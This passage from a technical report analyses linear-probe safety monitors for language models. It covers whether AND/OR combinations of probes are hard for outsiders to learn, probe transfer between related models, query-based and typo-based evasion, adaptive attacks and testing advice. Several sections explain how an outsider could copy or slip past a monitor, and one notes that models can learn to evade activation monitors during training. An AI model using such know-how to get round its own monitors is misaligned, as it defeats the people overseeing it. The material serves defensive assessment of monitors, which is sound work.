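One of those manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which an older hardness result for learning noisy polynomial thresholds depended on. The proof changes little, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues' theorem already implied the same hardness without the conjecture. Fortnow also had an AI model compile the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the theoretical computer science results. None of its titles concerns learning intersections of half-spaces, LWE or lattice problems.

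The lattice assumptions also appear intact. Vardi still treats LWE as a standard foundation of cryptography, and Tiegel writes that a 2^o(d) algorithm for the lattice problems would be a major breakthrough. The refutation of ETH doesn't provide such an algorithm. In Vardi's version of LWE, the secret has d entries that can each take d² values, so a formula describing it needs at least 2d log d variables. OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of only about √log d, which is too little to cancel the extra factor of log d. Solving LWE this way would therefore take longer than the 2^O(d) that existing methods need.

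Daniely and Vardi assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the output of a local pseudorandom generator from random bits. The refutation is consistent with this assumption, but it rules out the stronger assumption that telling them apart takes exponential time. Each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, so OpenAI's algorithm can find the seed in less than exponential time.

Vardi used AI tools, mainly GPT-6 Astra, to help develop the November hardness result, and then checked the work.

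### Two or three half-spaces

None of these results shows that a small, fixed number of half-spaces is hard for a general learner. Diakonikolas and colleagues state that nobody has proved a superpolynomial bound of this kind, even for SQ algorithms. Tiegel says there is no evidence of hardness for two half-spaces if the copy can take any form. Published monitors use about two or three half-spaces per rule, so the theory does not settle whether they are hard to learn.

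Daniely and Vardi give a bound for a fixed number k of half-spaces, but it is far too weak to protect a monitor. Assuming that one particular local generator is secure, they show that learning in n dimensions takes at least n^(βk) steps for some constant β. A conjecture about that generator allows β = 1/11. The bound is then n^0.18 for two half-spaces and n^0.27 for three, both less than the n steps needed to read a single example. Even for 30 half-spaces in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 7 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Tiegel's lattice bound is no better for a fixed k, because its exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows.

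For two half-spaces on arbitrary data, the fastest known algorithm, by Alman and colleagues, takes roughly 2^√n steps, but the true difficulty could be anywhere from that down to a low polynomial in n. Tiegel suggests where a proof of hardness might come from. Low-degree polynomials can represent the rules in both of Tiegel's constructions, so a learner can always learn them in time n^O(k). A stronger hardness bound would need rules that such polynomials can't represent, and Sherstov's theorem shows that some pairs of half-spaces meet this requirement. Nobody has yet found a way to hide such a pair in data so that every learner fails.

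## Judging whether hardness of learning protects a real monitor

Learning an intersection of two or three half-spaces hasn't been proved hard, but a builder might still rely on that difficulty to keep a monitor's rule secret. An outsider who sees only verdicts would have to reconstruct the intersection from labelled examples. For four probes in 4,096 dimensions with a margin of 0.01, the best guarantee in the earlier comparison was about 2^153 steps. With enough half-spaces, a fast learner would also break encryption schemes that cryptographers trust. The outsider also has less information than the learner in these theorems, who receives the activations. Without the rule, the outsider can't work out in advance which harmful inputs would pass.

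*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that computational hardness can make a classifier robust. The construction starts with a classifier that small input changes can fool, and attaches a digital signature to each input. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match, so an attacker has to forge a signature for the altered input. An attacker with unlimited time could do this, but it would take any other attacker far too long. Each input has its own pair of keys, and an error-correcting code prevents a small change from swapping one key for another.

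This protection holds even if the attacker knows the whole classifier, so it doesn't come from the difficulty of learning the rule. It also needs an honest original input to sign, but a person trying to evade a safety monitor writes the entire input, so a signature would only confirm that nobody had altered the harmful text. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can gain similar protection.

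### Worst-case data and real activations

The hardness theorems rule out a fast algorithm that works for every source of inputs, but a particular monitor on a particular model may still be easy to learn. Cryptographers need a stronger property, because an encryption scheme has to be secure for randomly chosen keys. Worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee this, and many NP-hard problems, such as graph colouring, have no such guarantee, according to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026). Almost all modern cryptography therefore depends on problems that are hard on average, according to *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013).

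Lattice problems are unusual because a method for solving random instances of some of them would also solve the hardest instances. But a builder fits a probe's weights to a concept that an outsider may be able to guess, rather than drawing them at random like an encryption key. The language model determines the activations, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble Tiegel's parallel pancakes.

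Activations may also vary in far fewer directions than their length suggests. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in 28 models, which is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe where the activations lie. It was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell again in the later ones, although the activations had the same length throughout. These estimates cover only the last token of multiple-choice questions. They also allow for curved surfaces, whereas a learner of half-spaces needs a flat space that contains the data. That flat space can have more dimensions than the estimate, as with a circle, which has an intrinsic dimension of one but only fits in a space of two or more dimensions.

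Tests with principal component analysis are more relevant because it uses flat spaces. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), probes based on the difference between class averages did almost as well on the leading 64 components as on full activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that peak accuracy stayed within a five-point range for 4 to 64 components. With 64 dimensions instead of 4,096, Patel and Vempala's bound for four probes with a margin of 0.01 falls from 2^233 to 2^29 steps, or about half a billion, ignoring constants and polynomial factors.

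Both studies fitted new probes in the smaller space, so a monitor whose existing probes use minor directions could be harder to copy. A builder can check this by training a copy on the leading 64 components, using the monitor's classifications as labels, and measuring how often the two agree on new texts.

With a wide margin, the number of examples needed to learn a monitor need not depend on the activations' dimension. *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) proves that k half-spaces with margin γ can be learned to within ε of the best achievable error from k^poly(log k/(εγ)) examples. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) refines this kind of algorithm, which projects the data onto fewer dimensions and fits a polynomial there. The 2024 guarantee is still useless in practice, because for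 four half-spaces with γ = ε = 0.1 it would require about 2^400 examples even if the unspecified polynomial equalled log k/(εγ). Low effective dimension is therefore a more serious threat than a wide margin to the argument that hardness of learning protects a monitor.

### When the concepts have names

An outsider who knows the concepts avoids the credit assignment problem, which causes much of the difficulty of learning several half-spaces. If the rule is "Threaten AND Taxation", they can collect threats and tax discussions separately, run both sets through the model, and fit one half-space to each concept. Each fit is an ordinary single-probe problem that takes seconds. Rozenfeld and colleagues needed 300 samples per concept for their detector, so four concepts would take about 1,200 short texts, which a language model can write.

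The outsider would then only need to learn how the monitor combines the probes. Each of the four probes either fires or doesn't, so there are 16 possible patterns. If the copied probes were exact, one verdict from the monitor for each pattern would be enough to determine the rule. By comparison, learning four unknown half-spaces to 10% error could take about 2.3 million examples.

If the builder adopts a shared rule, the outsider doesn't have to find the combination. Anyone with the same model and GAVEL's published rules and datasets could train nearly the same detector. Publishing the rule lets regulators and customers inspect what the monitor forbids, but the builder then can't count the rule's secrecy as a defence.

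SaP's facets have no names, so an outsider trying to copy them would still have to work out which facet produced each verdict (credit assignment). The outsider could avoid this by fitting a separate probe to each likely category of harm. These probes wouldn't reproduce SaP's facets but might give most of the same verdicts.

### Probes reused on related models

A company that keeps its probes private may still use a model related to public ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe fitted to one model works on that model's successors. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones and applied it unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a "distilled" reasoning model. DeepSeek made the distilled model by training the base model on 800,000 samples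 curated with its R1 model.

The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?", for example, is safe. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt left out of its training. The table gives the AUCs and the angle by which the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated in each successor.

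| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on distilled model | Rotation | AUC on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in performance. A probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, so some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect its output. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, though it was only 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models.

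Thresholds carried over much less well between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. At their default threshold, the base models' probes also flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, rising to 38 to 68% on the distilled models. The study covers only Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models and one distillation recipe. Its XSTest results come from 450 prompts and overlapping training sets, so the reported intervals are too narrow.

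Someone who has a successor's weights could therefore take a published probe for the base model and get a usable detector without collecting any labels. An outsider without those weights could only run the probe on the base model, and Tsatsos did not test whether its verdicts would match the hidden monitor's. The base model's probe and a probe fitted to the distilled model had weight vectors about 40° to 48° apart. Two such probes can have similar AUCs and still disagree on many prompts.

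Transfer between models of different sizes is less reliable. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes moved from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one from the same family worked reasonably well on most datasets but needed retraining for code and language.

### Evading a rule that is hard to learn

Even if nobody could learn the rule, an outsider would need only one harmful input that passes. The earlier AND rule with three independent probes misses 14.3% of harmful inputs, so an outsider who tried unrelated harmful inputs would need seven attempts on average. Under the OR rule, it would take about 8,000 attempts if the probes are independent, but only 20 if they all miss the same inputs. These figures depend on the monitor's error rates, not on how hard the rule is to learn. Rewordings of a single request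 tend to get the same verdict, so an outsider who tried only those would usually need more attempts.

Outsiders can also choose inputs based on earlier verdicts, which the main hardness theorems don't cover. Some rules remain hard to learn even then. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes Angluin and Kharitonov's proof of this for the decryption rules of certain public-key schemes. But intersections of half-spaces lack this protection, because Kwek and Pitt's algorithm learns them in polynomial time if it can query any point.

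Queries also help with evasion. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* proves that if one of a classifier's two classes forms a convex region, an attacker can evade the classifier with close to the smallest possible change to the input, using a number of queries polynomial in the dimension. This holds when the size of a change is measured by adding up the absolute changes to each coordinate.

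A defender can reply that these results assume the attacker can query any point in feature space, while a real outsider can send only text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, give this reply some support. They study activations shifted by adding a vector inside the model. Prompts form a countable set, so they can produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. Under assumptions that cover ordinary training, the probability that any prompt exactly reproduces a shifted activation is zero.

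Evasion doesn't require an exact match, though. The verdict depends only on which side of the boundary an activation is on, so a prompt that comes near the desired point may be enough. Countability doesn't rule out getting that near, since fractions are also countable and there is one as close as you like to any number. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues got past deployed classifiers using only text and yes-or-no verdicts, although their attempts raised many flags.

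A rule can also be easy to learn and hard to evade. If a scam can't work without a threat, and the threat detector scores every threat well above its threshold, publishing the rule doesn't help the scammer much. A builder should therefore assess the risk of learning and the risk of evasion separately.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can work through the following questions in order, since the early answers may make the later ones about learning irrelevant.

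1. What is public? The list should cover the model's weights, the concepts, the training texts, the probes, the thresholds and the rule. If the weights and concepts are public, the assessor should assume that an outsider can fit each probe separately.
2. What does the outsider learn from each verdict, and how many verdicts can one person collect? A silent alarm gives the outsider no label, and a blocked reply gives one. An explanation may also identify the facet.
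3. How many distinct probes are there, and in how many directions do the activations vary? Near-copies shouldn't count. For two or three probes, no theorem rules out a fast general learner.
4. How wide is the margin compared with the shift that ordinary rewording causes? A wide margin makes evasion harder, but it also makes the rule easier to learn. The builder should still prefer it, because evasion is the more direct danger.
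5. Does the monitor use AND or OR? With AND, the assessor should look for the probe that harmful inputs silence most easily. With OR, the weak cases are harmful inputs that violate only one facet.

Suppose a bank runs a customer assistant on an open model, and another company hosts a private model for researchers. The margins below are for a typical harmful input.

| Question | Bank's monitor | Research service's monitor |
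|---|---|---|
| Public information | Weights, concepts, training texts and rule | None |
| Feedback | Blocks the reply and names the concepts | Silent alarm to a reviewer |
| Distinct probes | 4 | 12, after removing copies from 30 |
| Margin | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Shift from rewording | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rule | AND | OR |

An outsider can fit the bank's four probes from the public texts, so hardness theorems offer no protection. The margin is also smaller than the shift from ordinary rewording, so a customer could accidentally keep one of the probes from firing. Hiding the rule now wouldn't fix this. The bank could loosen the weakest probe's threshold or replace that probe's concept with several alternatives joined by OR, then measure the false alarms again.

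The research service gives its users no labels, so even the fastest learner would have no data to learn from. The same would hold if the monitor had only one probe. The monitor's margin of 1.7 comes from inputs that exceed three perpendicular facets by 1 each, and it is more than three times the shift caused by rewording. The assessor should check whether some kinds of harm exceed only one facet, which would reduce the margin to about 1. A silent alarm also lets the harmful reply go out before anyone reviews it. If the company started blocking replies instead, users would see verdicts, and the assessor would have to answer the second question again.

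Hardness of learning matters most in a case between these two, such as when a monitor with unnamed facets runs on an open model and visibly blocks replies. The outsider could then pair activations with verdicts but wouldn't know which facet caused each alarm. Even then, ordinary training might produce a good copy of the monitor, though theory doesn't guarantee it.

### Measures that limit what an outsider can learn

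If the monitor doesn't give reasons for its alarms, the outsider still faces the credit assignment problem. If an OR monitor names the concept behind each alarm, the outsider learns which facet each flagged text belongs to and can fit the facets one at a time. Under an AND rule, an alarm already means that every probe fired, so the explanation adds little except the concepts' names. Scores would reveal even more, because they show how close a text came to the threshold. Auditors do need explanations, and Rozenfeld and colleagues count it as an advantage that GAVEL shows which rule and tokens caused an alarm. The builder can keep those details in an internal log, but then an innocent user whose request was blocked won't know what to change.

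Limiting repeated inputs near the monitor's boundary makes the boundary slower to locate. Finding one facet in 4,096 dimensions takes about 82,000 freely chosen queries, or more than two years at 100 a day. If the activations vary in only 64 dimensions, it takes 1,280 queries, or 13 days. The limit doesn't stop someone who succeeds on the seventh attempt. It also can't be too strict, because ordinary users send some borderline inputs by chance.

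An outsider can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different users. It gives each request a suspicion score, and if a group accumulates enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together. In simulated traffic, it caught cyberattacks split across accounts about 30% earlier than a monitor that judged each conversation separately, with negligible delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage narrowed as benign traffic grew. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that judging similar queries together cut the success rates of two known automated searches from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but did not stop searches adapted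 to it.

Keeping the training data private makes a probe harder to copy exactly. This gives less protection if the probe detects a named concept, such as threats or tax discussions, because an outsider can write new examples of the concept and train a similar probe. Keeping the thresholds private may be more useful. Tsatsos, and separately Sadhu and colleagues, found that a probe's direction carried over to new data better than its threshold did. A builder could therefore use a shared rule and public concept examples but calibrate the thresholds on private conversations.

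Periodic refitting makes old labels and copies useless only if the verdicts change enough. A probe refitted to the same concept with similar data may flag nearly the same texts. In Tsatsos's study, old probes remained accurate even when the language model changed. Changing the concepts, the layer or the training examples is more likely to invalidate a copy. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* leaves open whether its guarantee extends to a classifier that adapts during the queries. After each refit, the builder also has to recalibrate the thresholds and measure the combined false-alarm rate again on fresh conversations.

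## Testing probe monitors on real models

An assessor can read what a developer has published, but has to measure miss rates and the effect of rewording on the real model. The results can depend heavily on the test data. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) fitted a linear probe to tell malicious prompts from benign ones, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 public datasets. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious ones at a 1% false-alarm rate. On datasets left out of training, it caught 38.9%, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset.

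### What a convincing test contains

A good test covers inputs unlike the training data, ordinary noise such as typing errors, and harmless inputs that sound harmful. It also includes people who know about the monitor and try to get past it. Many published attacks target only the language model, so testers need to define what counts as knowing about the monitor. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) calls an attack adaptive only if its author used a monitor's scores or verdicts to build it. Rewording a request until the language model stops refusing doesn't count, because the attacker has adapted only to the model. Practising on one's own copy of the monitor does count, even without access to the one in use.

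A test of a combined rule should report results for each probe as well as for the rule. Suppose typing errors hardly affect a threat probe but often keep a payment probe from firing, and the two probes' errors are independent. The table shows the share of harmful inputs caught.

| | Threat probe | Payment probe | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 96% | 95% | 91.2% | 99.8% |
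| Text with typing errors | 95% | 70% | 66.5% | 98.5% |

The AND rule's result shows a problem but not which probe needs fixing. The OR rule's result barely changes, so a builder who saw only that result could miss that one probe had become much weaker.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Google's study of probes for Gemini is one of the most carefully designed. Kramár and colleagues reported nine error rates, four for kinds of harmless input and five for kinds of attack. They took harmless training prompts from one Google product and test prompts from another. They set thresholds using harmless prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding requests. Very long prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) appeared only in the test.

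The earlier table from this study covered prompt length. The next table covers other kinds of input, and its last row shows a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the monitor.

| Monitor | Attacks over several turns missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 63% | 70% | 48% | 11% | 8% |
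| Linear probe, highest moving average | 5% | 3% | 14% | 17% | 75% |
| Small neural network, highest ten-token average | 26% | 2% | 42% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 9% | 21% | 14% | 20% |

No monitor is best in every column. The moving-average probe misses few attacks but flags three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The neural-network probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, misses 42% of the disguised attacks. Its weighted error is still only 2.6%, mainly because false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses.

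Some of these columns are also based on little data. The published percentages for the harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so there were evidently 61 conversations. The selected probe flagged seven of them, which is consistent with an underlying false-positive rate of about 6% to 22%.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on examples written by GPT-4o and tested it on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The average AUC was above 0.91. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe's detection rate was 43%, as mentioned earlier, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Real traffic would probably be harder, because the researchers removed test examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. But as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it significantly, and a builder can usually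 collect that many.

How a linear probe is fitted affects how well it performs on a new benchmark. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained probes on six safety benchmarks and tested them on a seventh, holding out each benchmark in turn, for each of nine language models. They measured separation, the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts divided by the typical spread within each group. The table gives averages for the three benchmarks they had designated as hard.

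| How the weights were fitted | Separation in training | Separation on the new benchmark | Average share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.80 | 0.85 | 31% |
| Difference between class averages | 1.06 | 0.95 | 92% |

Both methods produce flat boundaries, so flatness can't explain the difference. Logistic regression uses whatever best separates the training prompts, which probably includes quirks of those benchmarks. The last column exaggerates this weakness, because the regression probes lost most of their separation but started so far ahead that they ended only slightly behind. When Sim and Park combined probes from every layer, the two methods had the same average AUC on new data across all seven benchmarks, 0.889. On familiar benchmarks, regression was ahead by 0.954 to 0.911.

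A builder who expects traffic to resemble the training data should therefore prefer regression. If the traffic is hard to predict, it makes sense to fit both and compare them on a dataset that neither was trained on.

### Harmless inputs that sound harmful

Words associated with danger can set off a probe in harmless text, as the "emergency" exit did in the food-delivery example. McKenzie and colleagues found that humour sometimes had the opposite effect, lowering the scores of high-stakes prompts, and that ethical-sounding language could also mislead the probe, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering".

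Expert conversations are especially hard to monitor because a biologist and someone planning an attack may use the same terms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a linear probe rely less on isolated words. During training, they averaged scores over 16-token windows, then averaged the eight highest-scoring windows instead of letting the highest one dominate. They also penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they report a 35.55% improvement in detection over strong probes that score text as it arrives.

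This resembles an AND rule applied to different parts of a text, but the top eight windows can all come from the same part. The windows move forward one token at a time, so a single high-scoring token raises the average of 16 overlapping windows, and eight of those can fill the top eight places. Non-overlapping windows would be a stricter test of whether the evidence is spread through the conversation. He and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms remain a problem in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

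Some apparent false alarms reflect a difference in policy between the training and test data. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on OpenAI's moderation data, where a linear probe flagged 33% of the texts labelled harmless. The flagged texts included crude sexual jokes, which the training dataset's rules might well forbid. A builder should relabel a sample under the policy the monitor will enforce before treating such results as errors.

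### Typing errors

David and colleagues also tested the probe on prompts with about three small typing errors each, mostly near the end, such as a neighbouring key, a misplaced capital or a full stop instead of a question mark. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4% without the errors. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting it alone would have hidden the problem.

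The probe was vulnerable because it read only the activation at the last token of the user's message. In three language models, a typing error rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length stayed about the same. If an activation has length R, a rotation by an angle φ moves it a distance of

2R sin(φ/2)

The errors therefore moved activations by 0.73R to 0.94R. In Llama-3.1-8B, they rotated activations ten tokens later by about 5 degrees, or 0.08R. Someone building a monitor can compare a probe's margin with these distances, although only movement along the probe's weight vector changes its score.

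Because the disturbance fades quickly, the monitor can avoid most of it by reading a little later. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the activation at the end of that text, and then discarded the text so it couldn't affect the reply. This added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request. They compared this method with training the original probe on text that contained errors.

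| Probe | Caught, clean text | Caught, typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last token | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Same probe, trained with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reads after the added text | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The repair helped less on the held-out datasets. It raised detection there from 38.9% to 47.2%, so the probe still missed more than half of the malicious prompts.

Using the whole message also helped. Three probes that did this lost at most half a percentage point when the errors were near the end. When every second word contained an error, a probe that weighted some tokens more than others lost 3.8 points, but one that averaged a neural network's output over all tokens lost 16.8.

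Typing errors could lower the detection rate of an AND rule more than that of a single probe. If three probes each went from catching 97.4% of prompts to 85.4% and their misses were independent, the rule would go from 92.4% to 62.3%. The loss would be smaller if the probes missed the same prompts, as they probably would if they all read the last token. An OR rule works better when the probes read different positions.

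### More flexible boundaries

A probe can have a curved boundary if its score includes products of the activation's entries. Oldfield and colleagues call their version a truncated polynomial classifier. It starts with an ordinary linear probe and adds terms of higher degree one at a time:

s(x) = c + w·x + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·x)² + …

Here c is a constant, each uᵣ is a direction learned in training, and λᵣ is its weight. The full classifier continues to the fifth degree. Because training leaves the earlier terms unchanged, the monitor can stop after any degree. It can classify clear cases with the linear part and compute further terms only when the score is close to the boundary.

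The squared terms let one classifier approximate an AND rule. In the earlier example, the threat probe fires when x₁ > 2 and the payment probe when x₂ > 2. Let t = x₁ − 2 and m = x₂ − 2, and flag the input if

t + m + tm > 0

This gives 3 at (3, 3), −3 at (3, 0) and (0, 3), and −1 at (1, 1), so it matches the AND rule at all four points. But it also gives 3 at (−1, −1), because the product of two negative scores is positive, so the classifier raises an alarm even though neither probe fires. The classifier therefore imitates the AND rule only where the data constrain it.

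The curved boundary performed slightly better on real prompts. Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with many adversarial prompts, and tested on its test set of about 1,700 prompts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Language model | Linear probe | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
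| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial scored 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. Changing the data mattered far more than changing the shape of the boundary, since the linear probe for Gemma scored 97.8 on held-out examples from the training set, almost ten points higher than on the test set.

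On Gemma, the polynomial's accuracy was almost ten points higher than the linear probe's in two categories, private information about individuals and social stereotypes, which is a larger gain than its average across categories. On ToxicChat, which was not used in training, it flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe, and caught slightly more of the toxic ones. It caught all 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench and the linear probe caught 198, but a monitor with a true miss rate of 1.5% would still have a 5% chance of catching all 200.

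Making a probe more flexible doesn't help if it reads the wrong token. When David and colleagues replaced their last-token probe with a neural network reading the same token, typing errors lowered its score by 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe's 12.0. Flexibility also didn't help when Sim and Park combined three ways of scoring each layer. On their hard benchmarks, the combination caught 29% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, while scores based only on distances to the class averages caught 38%.

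Adding layers was more useful, at least on familiar benchmarks. At the same false-alarm rate, the best single-layer probe caught 69% of unsafe prompts, while a weighted sum of linear probes from every layer caught 75%. A weighted sum of linear scores is a linear score on all the layers' activations joined into one vector, so the combined monitor still has one flat boundary. Its improvement is therefore not evidence for AND or OR rules.

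### A cheap probe before an expensive monitor

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for less compute-intensive ways to detect requests about biological weapons. They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test included about 4,000 harmful questions, disguised in familiar and new ways, and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful replies from another model.

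Their score emphasised performance at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. A linear probe that took the highest moving average over the prompt did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6% as much. Retraining only the main model's last layer gave results close to those of a classifier that used 25% as much. The researchers estimate that the retrained layer would add about 4% to the main model's computation and a probe about 0.1%, but these figures are illustrative because the model's design is confidential.

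In a two-stage version, the probe dismisses prompts with low scores and sends the rest to a large classifier. The average cost for harmless prompts is

cost of the probe + share sent on × cost of the classifier

If the probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the main model, the classifier uses 100%, and the probe passes 5% of harmless prompts to the classifier, then monitoring harmless prompts uses an average of 5.1% as much computation as the main model. Cunningham and colleagues found that such arrangements could reduce the computation used for monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

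This is an AND rule, because the system flags a prompt only if both stages do. It sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone, which the researchers attribute to the two stages making different errors. Suppose the probe passes 99% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones to the classifier, and the classifier alone would flag 90% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the system flags 89.1% of harmful prompts and 0.2% of harmless ones. The builder can then loosen the classifier's threshold to catch more harmful prompts.

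The same arrangement is fragile if someone learns to keep the probe's score low. If the probe sent on only half of a certain kind of harmful prompt, the system could catch at most half of them, however good the classifier was. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this. The human testers in their data had attacked a different model and knew nothing about the probes, so the results don't show how well the two stages would work against a targeted attack.

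Kramár and colleagues used a different arrangement, in which the language model classifies a prompt only when the probe's score is in an uncertain middle range. A very high score triggers an alarm by itself, and a very low one still lets the prompt through without a check by the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Builders who adopt either arrangement can also send a random sample of low-scoring prompts to the language model to estimate how many harmful prompts the probe misses.

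### Testers who know the monitor

Determined testers who know about a probe often get past it. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that one probe caught 65% of the inputs designed to avoid it and a probe on a different model caught none. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

A language model can also learn to evade activation monitors during training, according to work by McGuinness, Serrano and others that He and colleagues cite. Developers should therefore retest a monitor whenever they retrain the model, especially if the monitor's scores influenced the training.

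Nobody appears to have published a test of an AND rule made of linear probes against attackers who know the rule. GAVEL was tested on disguised conversations, but these did not target its detectors, which were not linear probes. The closest evidence on how several monitors perform against an adaptive attacker concerns OR rules. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used up to three extra classifiers and raised an alarm if any of them disagreed too much with the main one. The benefit levelled off with more classifiers. SaP, another OR rule, gave almost no protection against adaptive attacks.

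These results don't show how well an AND rule would work. With fixed thresholds, an AND rule that included the 65% probe could have caught at most 65% of those inputs. But the builder can use looser thresholds under AND, which increases the margins.

Suppose three perpendicular probes have independent scores on benign inputs, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1.64 for one probe, 0.34 for each probe under AND, and 2.12 for each under OR. The table shows how far two harmful inputs would have to move to avoid an alarm.

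| Scores on the three probes | First probe alone | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 1.36 | 2.66 | 1.52 |
| 3, 3, 0.5 | 1.36 | 0.16 | 1.24 |

The AND rule has the widest margin when all three concepts are strongly present, but the narrowest when even one is weak. If the probes' false alarms all fell on the same inputs, the builder couldn't loosen the thresholds, and the AND rule would lose its advantage even in the first row.

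The missing experiment should compare a single probe, an AND rule and an OR rule at the same measured false-alarm rate. Testers should know the probes, thresholds and rule, and have the same number of attempts against each monitor. An attempt should count as evasion only if the model's reply is still harmful. Recording every probe's score on every attempt would show whether testers always defeat the AND rule through the same weak concept. If they do, the builder could replace that concept.
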